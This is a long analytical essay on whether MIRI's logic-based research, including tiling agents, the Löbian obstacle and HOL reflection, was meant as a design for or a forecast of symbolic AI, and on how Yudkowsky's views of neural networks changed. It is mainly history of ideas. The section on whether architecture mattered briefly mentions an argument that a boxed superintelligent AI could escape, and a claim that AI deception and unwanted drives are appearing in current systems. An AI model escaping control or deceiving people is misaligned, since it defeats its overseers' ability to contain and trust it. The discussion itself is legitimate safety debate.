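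Proving more theorems does not increase the risk that an AI's axioms are false. If the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true. If there is a 1% chance that they are false, a billion theorems share that single 1% risk, and only errors in the checking or the hardware add to it. Yudkowsky also thought that logic suited early self-modification because it would take place inside a computer chip, where engineers use a good deal of energy to keep every component in a definite state. He wrote that first-order logic represents most other environments poorly.

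Yudkowsky concluded only that "something like mathematical reasoning" might be appropriate for certain types of self-modification, during some stages of an AI's development. In the comments he added that the eventual solution might not use theorems at all, though it might still have "logic-like properties". This gives hedged support to the preference claim, for one kind of decision. It doesn't support the forecast, since developers might ignore the advice and build something dangerous. But a reader could fairly say that Yudkowsky wanted proofs, or something close to them, inside a real AI.

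### Other ways to limit the risk

Jonah Sinick, a commenter on the post, pointed out that the risk per change does not have to be tiny from the start. If the risks are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to only about 1.1%, however many changes follow. Another commenter asked why independent risks would fall like that. Sinick drew a comparison with the Chinese economy, which had stagnated for a long time but had since come much closer to growing reliably. Sinick expected an AI's goals to become more stable in a similar way.

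The arithmetic is right, but most of the difficulty remains. In Sinick's series, the tenth change already has a risk of one in 100 billion. Other series fall more slowly, but keeping the total risk over a billion changes near 1% requires an average risk of about one in 100 billion, whatever their order. Someone would still have to explain how an AI becomes that reliable, and an economy that usually grows is weak evidence for this kind of reliability.

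Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, questioned the assumption of independence. He suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. A chance of moving away from failure balances any chance of moving towards it, which can limit the probability of failure over very long periods even if things can go wrong at every step.

Fallenstein worked out what this would mean. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's quality, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. If the expected next value of X is at least its present value at every step, then its expected value at any later time is at least its starting value. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value cannot exceed the probability that X is above 0. So the probability of never reaching 0 is at least the starting value.

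For example, let X start at 0.99 and move up or down by 0.01 with each toss of a fair coin, stopping permanently if it reaches 1. Every toss has a 50% chance of making things worse, yet the chance that X ever reaches 0 is only 1%.

Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal of having a good chance of never failing, without showing how to achieve it. Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, since test results in one setting may not hold in another. Steinhardt replied that restating a goal can suggest ways to achieve it. For example, an AI might accept a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks.

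Steinhardt's example shows that logic is not the only mathematics that can limit risk over a long run. But the condition on X must hold at every step, including steps taken by successors much smarter than the original designers. It holds in the coin example because the odds are given. For an AI, somebody would have to define X and justify the odds, and no one in the discussion had a way to do either.

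### Fallenstein's forecast

In the interview, Muehlhauser raised Steinhardt's objection, and Fallenstein's answer is probably the best evidence for the misreading. Fallenstein said that martingales would allow slightly larger risks, but that the AI would still need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites. Experiments could not provide that confidence, because what matters is how the AI behaves after it has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, which nobody can simulate without already having comparable resources. The AI would therefore have to reason abstractly and be nearly certain of its conclusions. "There is exactly one way we know how to do this," Fallenstein said, referring to formally verified proof.

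Fallenstein therefore predicted that a realistic "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity, would probably have components that do logical reasoning, or something very like it. Muehlhauser observed that logic-based AI was generally far less capable than machine learning, and asked whether only a small part of the system would be logical, much as engineers formally verify only small parts of flight-control software. Fallenstein expected more than that, with the AI proving theorems about *all* of its own components.

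This surprised Muehlhauser, who understood that formal verification scales badly and that people need many hours to write a correct specification. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would be smarter than people and would not tire of filling in boring lemmas. Designers might also give an AI intuitions about code that, unlike human intuitions, translate easily into formal proofs.

A reader who concluded that MIRI expected logic to play an important role in advanced AI had therefore understood part of the interview correctly. But Fallenstein had also called the agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model", and denied that a realistic AI would literally prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. Such an AI would use probabilities to reason about most things in its surroundings. It would use them even when reasoning about itself, proving only how its code behaves on ideal hardware and then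 estimating the effect of faults such as a cosmic ray hitting a transistor.

Fallenstein gave image processing as an example. The AI might rely on a learning algorithm without fully understanding why it works, because experience shows that it does and the AI can recover from a mistake about an image. The AI might still prove that the algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps. Fallenstein thought experience would not be enough for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

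The forecast also covers only AI that people have succeeded in making safe, which may be very different from the AI they actually build. It is about how a system reasons about itself, whatever the system is made of. In 2013 the distinction between how a system reasons and what it is made of was easy to miss, because the theorem provers people knew were hand-written programs. It became much clearer once neural networks could write long formal proofs. Their success also removes some of Muehlhauser's doubt about scale, but not the doubt about specifications.

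In the interview, Fallenstein gave two reasons for expecting MIRI's results to matter, and only one depends on logic. That reason was that a safe AI would probably need formal proofs to be confident enough in its rewrites. The other was that arguments like Löb's also limit simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. If so, the results matter beyond logic.

Fallenstein and Steinhardt continued the argument online later that year. Steinhardt proposed that an AI accept a change to its code only with a proof that the change is safe. To keep the proofs manageable, it could restrict itself to code that is easy to analyse. For example, it might divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every group that could follow from each, so that a program could check the whole list.

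Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started with requiring a proof for each change. The difficulty arises when the new program will itself use proofs to approve changes. The designers of the first AI in a line of a million cannot examine the last one, so they and the first AI both need a general argument about successors, and that argument runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Steinhardt wanted concrete examples, and thought that those from existing work on program analysis suggested Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only formal toy models, explaining that nobody knew how to write down a general AI of any kind. That was reasonable, but it left Steinhardt without the concrete examples. Steinhardt was proposing formal proofs too, and the two disagreed mainly about whether Löb's theorem would get in the way, which outsiders could easily miss.

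### Components built from the ground up

In 2015 Nate Soares, who had recently become MIRI's director, described a broader preference that didn't mention proof. He wrote in *MIRI's Approach* that the institute concentrated on newly designed software rather than, say, emulations of human brains, partly because a highly reliable AI would need "at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency".

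Soares illustrated the danger of lacking such understanding with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used genetic programming, which generates many candidate designs and keeps varying the best, to produce a circuit that oscillates. One of the resulting circuits used its tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors that a human engineer would have relied on. It would have been useless away from that computer, and tests on a simulated board would not have revealed the problem unless the simulation included radio waves. Soares concluded that testing a powerful search process is necessary, but that people also need to understand why it should produce only acceptable solutions.

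Another of Soares's examples sounds more like symbolic AI. It involves a program whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. To compare plans, the program must find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and estimate how many have the right bonds. It must still be able to find them after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares asked where in the data structure the carbon atoms would be, and presented the design of such a model as an unsolved problem. The program only needs to be able to find the representation, which a learning system might have formed, but someone who knows Cyc will picture an entry labelled "carbon" that a person typed in.

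This supports a preference for systems that people can understand, and hand-written logic is only one candidate. Soares mentioned researchers developing transparency tools for neural networks, and considered it quite plausible that early superintelligent systems would not be human-designed software. He also rejected outright the idea that MIRI's work depended on a particular architecture, since he expected solutions to its problems to help whichever one future systems used.

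Two years earlier, a speaker explaining MIRI's strategy had distinguished between a preferred way to build AI and a forecast of how it would be built. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record kept by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, the speaker said that the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms, and contrasted this with what one would build from the ground up with safety in mind. Someone who heard only about the second approach might well have taken it for a prediction.

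### Work on theorem provers

Some of MIRI's work looked like an attempt to build a system. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) extended HOL4, an existing theorem prover for higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and functions as well as individual objects. The extension implements the principle "if φ is provable, then φ", which the tiling agent lacks.

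They got it by assuming more than ordinary HOL does. The extra assumption is a large cardinal, an infinity so big that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. The argument then runs as follows:

1. With the large cardinal, they construct a model of HOL inside HOL, a mathematical universe in which all of HOL's axioms hold.
2. HOL is sound, so whatever it proves is true in that universe.
3. They show that φ means the same inside the universe as outside it.
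4. So if HOL proves φ, then φ holds.

Löb's theorem does not block this, because the system with the large cardinal proves the soundness only of the system without it. In the sequence of theories from the tiling work, T(1) likewise proves the soundness of T(0). Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to implement model polymorphism, a technique intended for verifying systems that can replace themselves.

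According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar and others had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for HOL to prove something and what counts as a model of HOL. Kumar had also shown that a model of set theory inside HOL would yield a model of HOL. The new work obtained the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

Fallenstein and Kumar built software, so their work gives the claim that logic models are plans for symbolic AI more support than any argument about ideal agents could. But the software produces theorems about formulas and has no goals and takes no actions. Specialists could read the paper without thinking about AI. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, recounts that twelve anonymous reviewers assessed recent MIRI papers for a grant decision. One reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews*,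 treated Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper as research on proof assistants, comparing it with work on Agda, Coq and Idris in which people write a proof procedure inside a logic and prove once and for all that it is sound.

MIRI's next step sounded even more like an engineering project. In *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016), MIRI advertised for someone "to develop theorem provers with self-referential capabilities". The new fellow would begin by implementing a strongly typed programming language within itself. MIRI preferred applicants who knew a language with dependent types, such as Agda, Coq or Lean. In these languages a type can express a mathematical statement, and a program of that type counts as a proof of the statement. A language that can describe itself can therefore also represent its own proofs.

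Taken alone, the opening words of the advertisement describe a plan to build theorem provers, and an outsider who knew nothing else about MIRI would almost certainly have read them that way. MIRI then said the purpose was to understand "autonomous systems that can prove theorems about systems with similar deductive capabilities". The provers were to be research tools for modelling how software reasons about itself. This purpose weakens the plan claim but gives some support to the dependence claim, because the research matters most if important AI systems will reason by proof or in a similar way.

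Outsiders later had less to go on, because MIRI announced that it would not release the technical details of its work any time soon. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* says that MIRI's staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional programming language, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. They wanted theoretical abstractions that would help them reason coherently about the systems they were building. Someone who already believed that MIRI was building a logical AI would have found this suggestive, but it is weak evidence, since neural networks can be written in Haskell and type theory applies to all sorts of programs.

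### "Provably" Friendly AI

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reports that the institute's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people often took them as a promise of complete safety.

The post compares safe AI with cryptography, where "provable security" has a similar problem. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. His definition of security also left out attackers who could trick a user into decrypting a chosen message, and Ron Rivest soon noticed that they would have a much easier task. A proof can also contain an error, as in the digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. Two years later another group exposed the error and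 broke the scheme. MIRI drew the same lesson for AI, that a formal definition of "friendly" might omit something people care about and that the proof might contain a mistake.

So far this is a warning against trusting proofs too much. But MIRI summed up its position by saying that a Friendly AI might work if people proved it correct, and that without a proof "it definitely won't work". This makes proof necessary for safety, a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky's statement a few months earlier that something like proof might suit some self-modifications. MIRI softened the claim in a footnote, saying that it did not expect to verify a whole AI and suggesting that people might design only the top layer of control for formal proof. Two months earlier, Fallenstein had told MIRI's interviewer that an AI would prove theorems about all its parts. The two views are compatible because MIRI's footnote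 was about proofs by people before they run the system, while Fallenstein was describing proofs by the AI afterwards, but a casual reader of both would have had trouble seeing that.

According to the same post, people often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but its author had found no example of him using the phrase. In October 2014 MIRI updated the post with several passages that a reader had found. In one, from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. In another, from December of that year, he described programmers with deep insight into intelligence who would directly create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He called this the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI.

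This is Yudkowsky's strongest statement in support of the preference claim, and it comes close to a plan, since the institute still hoped at that time to build a Friendly AI itself. In it he also favours a mind that its programmers design and understand over one that emerges from trial and error. Someone who learned about MIRI from passages like these and then opened a paper full of first-order logic would naturally have connected the two.

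An earlier comment, from a mailing list in 2005, explains better what Yudkowsky wanted from proof. He compared an AI's rewrites of its own code to the design of a computer chip. No known algorithm could prove a chip design correct unaided, but if people choose the intermediate steps, a machine can check the whole proof. The value of proof, he wrote, was not certainty. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. (Consistency isn't quite enough, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as one of the tiling constructions does. In 2013 Yudkowsky required the axioms to be true.)

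He hoped that an AI could handle such proofs about its own rewrites once it could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. This requires strong reasoning ability but leaves open whether people write the AI by hand or train it.

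## What MIRI researchers expected advanced AI to be built from

Yudkowsky rejected symbolic AI in print years before he wrote the tiling paper. He also doubted for a long time that neural networks would lead to human-level AI. People who later argued about his forecasts often assumed that anyone who doubted neural networks must have believed in symbolic AI.

### A mind in five layers

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 and published in a 2007 book, describes a mind as five layers. The bottom layer is ordinary program code. The layers above it are, in order, the senses, concepts, thoughts (which combine concepts), and deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts solve problems.

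Yudkowsky thought concepts in symbolic AI were impoverished. A typical program might contain a token named APPLE linked to another named FRUIT. The names mean something to the programmer, but the program would run the same if someone renamed the tokens X1 and X2. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a mind forms its concepts from sensory experience and can use them to imagine things. The essay draws more on cognitive science and evolutionary psychology than on logic.

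The essay didn't anticipate deep learning either. Researchers would design the layers and work out how they fit together, and learning would take place within that design. This approach relies heavily on human engineering but not on hand-written facts, so it doesn't fit into a choice between symbolic AI and neural networks.

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Yudkowsky made fun of both. He imagined people who can add in their heads but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build adding machines by entering sums one at a time, much as Cyc's staff entered facts, and the machines fail on any sum that nobody has entered. One expert proposes a machine that understands ordinary language, so that it can pick up sums from the Web. Another proposes training a neural network, which would add without its creators knowing how. Yudkowsky's point was that these people were all trying to work around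 their ignorance of addition instead of learning how it works.

The joke has partly come true. Large language models learned some arithmetic from text, much of it from the Web, and researchers can only partly explain how. Yudkowsky was right about addition, since a pocket calculator is still simpler and more reliable. But people who tried to build intelligence without first understanding it got much further than he expected.

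### The 2008 posts

*Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008) is the post people quote most often in this dispute. ("Connectionist" is an older word for approaches based on neural networks.) When strangers learned that Yudkowsky worked on AI, they often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, and he thought the question showed how successful the marketing of neural networks had been. He believed that "the type of systems usually termed GOFAI [symbolic AI] will not yield general intelligence", even on a computer the size of the moon. That directly answers the forecast claim, and he wrote it more than four years before the tiling paper.

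He directed most of his scorn at neural networks, or at least at their reputation. He complained that people who wanted a bold new idea in AI kept choosing one whose marketing campaign was thirty years old. He pointed out that neural networks had also been "failing" to produce real AI for all that time, meaning that they had not succeeded yet, but added that this alone did not support any particular conclusion.

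Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, have since disagreed about how much of a forecast this was. One thought the main lesson was to judge a proposal by its technical features, whichever camp it comes from. Another thought Yudkowsky was mocking the hopes for neural networks as well as a bad argument for them. The argument was that brains have lots of neurons and are intelligent, so a program with lots of artificial neurons will be intelligent too. This doesn't follow, because artificial neurons may lack whatever makes the brain's neurons work. A third commenter remembered being drawn to neural networks at the time by a better version, that human brains are neural networks and so some neural network must be capable of general intelligence. This shows only that success is possible, not when it will come or whether training will achieve it.

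Yudkowsky's hedge deserves some weight, but it covers only one fact, and the post as a whole is plainly unenthusiastic about neural networks. He was less guarded in *Magical Categories*, from the same year, where he called a neural network a "magical category-absorber" and asked sarcastically why nobody simply trained one on winning and losing chess games to produce winning moves. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used a neural network to beat the strongest conventional chess program. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and also searched through possible moves, so it did not use the method Yudkowsky had mocked. But its network had learned far more about good chess than he had implied one could.

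In 2008, some of Yudkowsky's best-known warnings were already about trained systems. *Magical Categories* mainly criticized a proposal to train machines to recognize human happiness from faces and voices, and then to make happiness their goal. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, because these would match what it had learned. He also retold a story, perhaps only a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without.

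### Why he preferred systems that people design

Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* explains his objection more fully. He wrote that neural networks and evolutionary programming had grown more powerful over decades, but that users cannot see how a neural network reaches its decisions, and that evolutionary programming produces code that may do things its makers didn't ask for. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal, and he thought these techniques were a poor basis for one.

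Yudkowsky favoured a system that its makers understood, with Bayesian probability theory as the standard for good reasoning. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he considered logic useful for checking that a chain of reasoning preserves truth, but nowhere near the centre of a mathematical account of thought. This fits his later hope for proofs about an AI's rewrites of its own code, because such proofs would use logic to check a chain of reasoning.

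All this is about how people ought to build AI. Yudkowsky could believe it and still fear that someone would succeed with opaque methods first, and the danger he saw in those methods gave him a reason to work on alternatives.

### What he got wrong about neural networks

His worst mistake was misjudging how soon neural networks would become powerful and how far they would go. The LessWrong commenter who remembered being drawn to neural networks in 2008 said they were unimpressive then, with few achievements better than success in handwritten-digit recognition contests. According to the commenter, almost everyone misjudged them except Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. But Legg based this forecast partly on discoveries in neuroscience that turned out to matter little.

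Another commenter saw clearer signs in a lecture that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave at Google in 2007. Hinton stacked layers of artificial neurons, each smaller than the last, until only a few dozen neurons remained. A second stack widened back to the size of the original image. He trained the network to reproduce images of handwritten characters. Since everything had to pass through the narrow middle, the network had to find a compact description of each image. A small ordinary network could then learn from labelled examples which description went with which character. Most of the training needed no labels, so researchers could use far more data. The commenter saw this as the first real leap in decades. The evidence existed in 2008, though it took unusual foresight to see how much would come of it.

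Yudkowsky took neural networks more seriously once they mastered Go. In January 2016 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search, had beaten a professional player. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that this, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory or self-driving cars, was a sign that little time might remain before advanced AI. He still underestimated what would follow. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled telling people that stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would not lead all the way to general AI. GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected, and when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In a TED talk that year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was at most two more breakthroughs the size of transformers away.

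Others connected with MIRI had expected advanced AI to come from machine learning. The speaker who explained the institute's strategy in 2013 thought the easiest route was a "massive kluge" of machine learning. In 2016 MIRI began a second research agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, and Soares wrote the same year that advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based. Fallenstein's 2013 forecast, by contrast, gave logical reasoning a substantial role, but it was about AI that people had managed to make safe, and it allowed for that AI to contain learning algorithms.

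### The 2022 exchange over the early work

People began to argue about these old opinions because they wanted to know how far to trust Yudkowsky's newer ones. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered this question in light of his record. Commenters on the post discussed whether it was fair to call *Levels of Organization* and related essays wrong.

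One commenter thought it was a mistake to call MIRI researchers wrong just because deep learning looks different. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had never said that deep learning or evolutionary methods couldn't work, or that all future AI would resemble "the Bayesian program and logical approach he favored".

The post's author answered that the essays were probably wrong for another reason. Nobody had built anything significant on them in the decade and a half since, although Yudkowsky had apparently expected a successor to the design to let a small group create general AI. The author also saw no sign of a path that was promising but slower than deep learning, and had the impression that Yudkowsky had expected logical approaches to be more powerful than deep learning, not just safer.

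The author was right that the design failed as a route to advanced AI. The commenter's defence is too generous if it means that Yudkowsky's preference was only about safety, because expecting a small group to succeed with a design is a judgment about its power. But neither point shows that the design was based on logic. The commenter's phrase "logical approach" suits Yudkowsky's later work on proofs better than an essay about senses and concepts. The two sides were therefore arguing about the merits of a logical approach that the essay had not clearly proposed.

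Later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argue that it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident that AI would improve extremely fast once it approached human level, because the arguments then had significant gaps. Yudkowsky's forecasts about symbolic AI and neural networks can also be judged by whether his confidence was reasonable at the time. He was very confident that symbolic AI would fail, and nothing since has counted against him. He was wrong about neural networks, but his sarcasm makes it hard to tell how confident he was, and therefore how badly the mistake reflects on his judgment.

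### Collier's review and the Facebook recollection

The dispute returned in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote that the systems in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts were hand-coded and that he, like mainstream researchers of the time, saw little potential in deep learning. Collier gave him credit for admitting this mistake, but wrote that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed" even though the new book was about neural networks. Collier thought it perhaps should have, because the most capable systems now learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

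*Magical Categories* weakens the historical part of this criticism, since Yudkowsky was already warning there about goals that a machine learns from examples. The paper doesn't answer the point about human writing, though. A machine trained only to recognize smiles has learned very little about what people care about, whereas a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing about it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that knowing what people value is different from sharing those values. Whether training on human text also leads a model to share them depends on how these networks work.

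Collier's complaint was about neural networks and hand-coding. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI was raising money late in 2025, made the stronger claim that Yudkowsky still thought around 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI. The commenter quoted Collier's passage and introduced it as a criticism of an unexplained shift.

Another participant called this "made up, as far as I can tell", quoted the remark about a computer the size of the moon, and added that *Levels of Organization* was also unfavourable to symbolic AI. The first commenter insisted that the statement was real and came from a Facebook group discussion, where Yudkowsky had said that deep learning was not the royal road to general AI. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might have distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI or changed his mind since 2008. The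 other participant asked for the original post and agreed that, if it existed, it would count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

Even if Yudkowsky did make the remark about the royal road, it doesn't show that he believed in symbolic AI. He might have expected a method that nobody had invented yet, or a combination of several. An earlier LessWrong post, apparently about the same Facebook discussion, distinguished better between the two claims. The poster recalled that Yudkowsky had treated the success of deep learning as evidence in its favour but still did not think it was the royal road. The poster also thought that Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI, but remembered this "less clearly". The 2025 comments left out this uncertainty. One of them dated the exchange to about 2017 and said that Yudkowsky had expected symbolic AI to succeed instead.

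In January 2026 the commenter found the old Facebook comments. On 18 January they added notes to several posts on the forum, saying that they had misremembered important details of exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, from around 2016 to 2018. In the notes, the commenter asks readers to treat the recollections as "unreliable memory". In one place they also crossed out the recollection.

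This leaves the claim about 2015 or 2016 without its main support. The correction does not show that Yudkowsky had said the opposite on Facebook, but his defenders in the dispute relied on what he published in 2008, not on Facebook posts. The best reason to think he had abandoned that view was one person's memory, which that person no longer trusts.

### Whether the architecture mattered

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied to the original comment, speaking for himself and not for Yudkowsky. As Sabien understood it, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build advanced AI. He had guesses, some of them wrong, but the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was "never a crux", meaning that his conclusion about the danger did not depend on it. On Sabien's account, any system clever enough to end wars or cure ageing would be extremely hard to make safe. Sabien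 thought that deep learning made things worse, because Yudkowsky had argued that the problem would be hard even if people understood every part of the machine, and with deep learning they don't.

Sabien compared this to predicting a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

Sabien also described a misunderstanding much like the one about logic models. People used to assure MIRI that any competent company would keep a dangerous AI disconnected from the internet, with a few trusted staff to talk to it. MIRI's researchers granted this favourable assumption for the sake of argument, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could escape even then. When companies later connected their systems to the internet as a matter of course, some critics concluded that MIRI had made a false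 prediction. Someone who reads the tiling paper as a forecast may be making the same mistake, since showing that a problem arises for an agent with true axioms and unlimited time is not the same as predicting that anyone will build that agent.

One critic in the discussion still objected that MIRI's claim, that everyone will die, is much narrower than "advanced AI will be hard to make safe". A powerful system might be unsafe without killing everybody, or might have no goals of its own and behave like a tool. The critic argued that MIRI needs facts about how real AI works to rule out these possibilities. The commenter with the Facebook recollection similarly objected that nobody would accept an argument about every imaginable kind of advanced AI without some assumptions about the technology. Sabien replied that MIRI's general predictions about deception and unwanted drives were already coming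 true in current systems.

Sabien's answer works best for the claim that alignment is difficult. It works less well for the claim that extinction is nearly certain, because the Stockfish comparison applies only if the AI opposes humanity, and how an AI is trained may affect whether it does. Sabien also made an exception for the possibility that some architecture would make reliable alignment achievable. That exception covers much of MIRI's early research, which was an attempt to find out how to build AI safely. Yudkowsky's opinions about architecture therefore mattered more to his search for a solution than to his belief that there was a problem.

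### How "GOFAI" changes its meaning

Another participant in the 2025 discussion complained that people were using "good old-fashioned AI" both in its strict sense and, much more broadly, for anything except deep learning. A huge range of methods fits only the broader sense. It includes evolutionary methods, support vector machines, which find a boundary between classes of data points, and program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that does a given job. Most of these involve no hand-written facts, and several learn from data.

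With both meanings in play, a weak argument can look convincing:

1. Yudkowsky doubted that deep learning would lead to general AI.
2. So he expected general AI to come from something other than deep learning.
3. Anything other than deep learning is GOFAI.
4. GOFAI consists of hand-written symbols and rules.
5. So he expected general AI to consist of hand-written symbols and rules.

Step 3 is true only in the broad sense of GOFAI and step 4 only in the strict sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Step 2 is also shaky, since someone who doubts one method may have no idea what will replace it.

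If GOFAI is taken broadly to mean everything except deep learning, it's fair to say that Yudkowsky favoured it in the 2000s, because he wanted a designed system and did not have deep learning in mind. In the strict sense, the statement is false. His 2008 remark makes sense only in the strict sense. In the broad sense, he would have been declaring that only deep learning could produce general intelligence, in a post that made fun of the excitement about neural networks. Each side in the dispute could therefore point to something true, and one side could see as a technicality the quotation that the other found decisive.

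### The forecasts and the tiling agent

The basic tiling agent only draws conclusions from axioms and acts on them. As a design for general AI, it would be the kind of system that Yudkowsky said in 2008 would fail on any computer, however large. Unless he had changed his mind by 2013, he can't have been presenting it as a picture of what advanced AI would be. Even if the Facebook recollection had been accurate, it would not show that the agent was meant as a design, because a simple logical agent can be used to study self-trust whether one expects AI to be hand-written or a neural network.

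His doubts about neural networks probably did influence what MIRI chose to study. If MIRI had expected large trained networks to reach human level within two decades, it would have had a strong reason to begin its machine-learning agenda well before 2016. It is fair to criticize MIRI's priorities for this, whether or not anyone there ever believed in symbolic AI.

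## How researchers explain their use of logic

Yudkowsky introduced the tiling agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, and wrote in the same post that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". In the comments, Jonah Sinick asked why this particular model should resemble any AI that people would build. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't claiming that the Löbian obstacle would stop people from building AI, that "This formalism would be good for an actual AI", or that a realistic agent would be the same agent scaled up, with probabilities and computing limits added.

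The last of these is the subtlest form of the misreading, because someone can admit that the model is unrealistic and still mistake it for an early design of an AI system.

Yudkowsky wrote this in 2013, before neural networks dominated AI research, so he can't have been making excuses for a failed forecast. Sinick then went to the other extreme and concluded that the paper's value must lie in motivating people to work on the problem. Yudkowsky rejected that too, believing the model had technical value, so he still had to explain how a model of an agent that nobody will build could help people who build real ones.

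### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Twelve anonymous reviewers assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight were outside experts. The outside experts judged how sound, new, difficult and significant the results were. The advisers also judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risks from AI.

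One of the three papers was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on the theorem prover HOL. The other two were forerunners of logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations. For example, the probabilities of two claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 1, even before anyone knows whether either is true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about learning from patterns. For example, after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should be as confident that some distant digit is a 5 as that it is a 3. The simplest methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

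The advisers knew MIRI's work well but described its outlook differently. One thought MIRI expected reliable reasoning to be so much like logical reasoning that anything preventing proofs would also hinder practical reasoners. Another wrote that MIRI "imagines a powerful agent that reasons in a very logical way", but added that MIRI hoped to learn about other kinds of agents too. The adviser who reviewed the paper on online learning guessed that MIRI expected AIs to rewrite themselves until they fitted a formal theory of good reasoning, in which case it would be safer to start with AIs that already fitted it.

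Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered each of these descriptions. Soares considered the first not quite right, because the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. The second was roughly right, though Soares would have put the emphasis elsewhere, and the third was plausible but not one of Soares's main concerns. Soares also wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal", and that advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI intended the HOL project to encourage specialists in software verification to develop tools for safety-critical systems that change as they run. People would use such a tool to check an AI, and the AI itself would not have to prove anything.

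In these answers, the researchers reject both the plan and the forecast. Soares was writing for a funder and had a motive to make the work look relevant, but his denial matches what Yudkowsky had written three years earlier.

Soares still preferred AI that people can understand. In the comments, Soares hoped that basic research could shift the whole field towards systems whose abstract reasoning people understand in a principled way, much as the field had already shifted from expert systems to deep learning. Soares thought the advisers were less optimistic about causing such a shift and less worried about what would happen without one.

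### A language for claims about programs

Soares's main reason for using logic has little to do with how an AI would think. The argument has four premises:

1. Any general AI will face questions whose answers follow from what it knows, but which it has no time to work out.
2. People are unlikely to make its reasoning about such questions reliable unless they understand in principle what good reasoning of this kind is.
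3. Many of the questions are about what programs will do, including the AI's own program.
4. A theory of this reasoning needs a precise way to state claims such as "this program outputs 7", and logic is the main tool mathematicians have for that.

On this account, logic provides the sentences, and probabilities express degrees of belief in them. In the same way, a meteorologist uses English to state a 70% chance of rain but doesn't derive the forecast from English grammar.

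Soares described choosing an action as a problem about a program's output. Let f(a) be how good the world will be if an AI takes action a. The AI has to find an action that makes f(a) large, but it cannot calculate f, so it needs sensible estimates of f's outputs.

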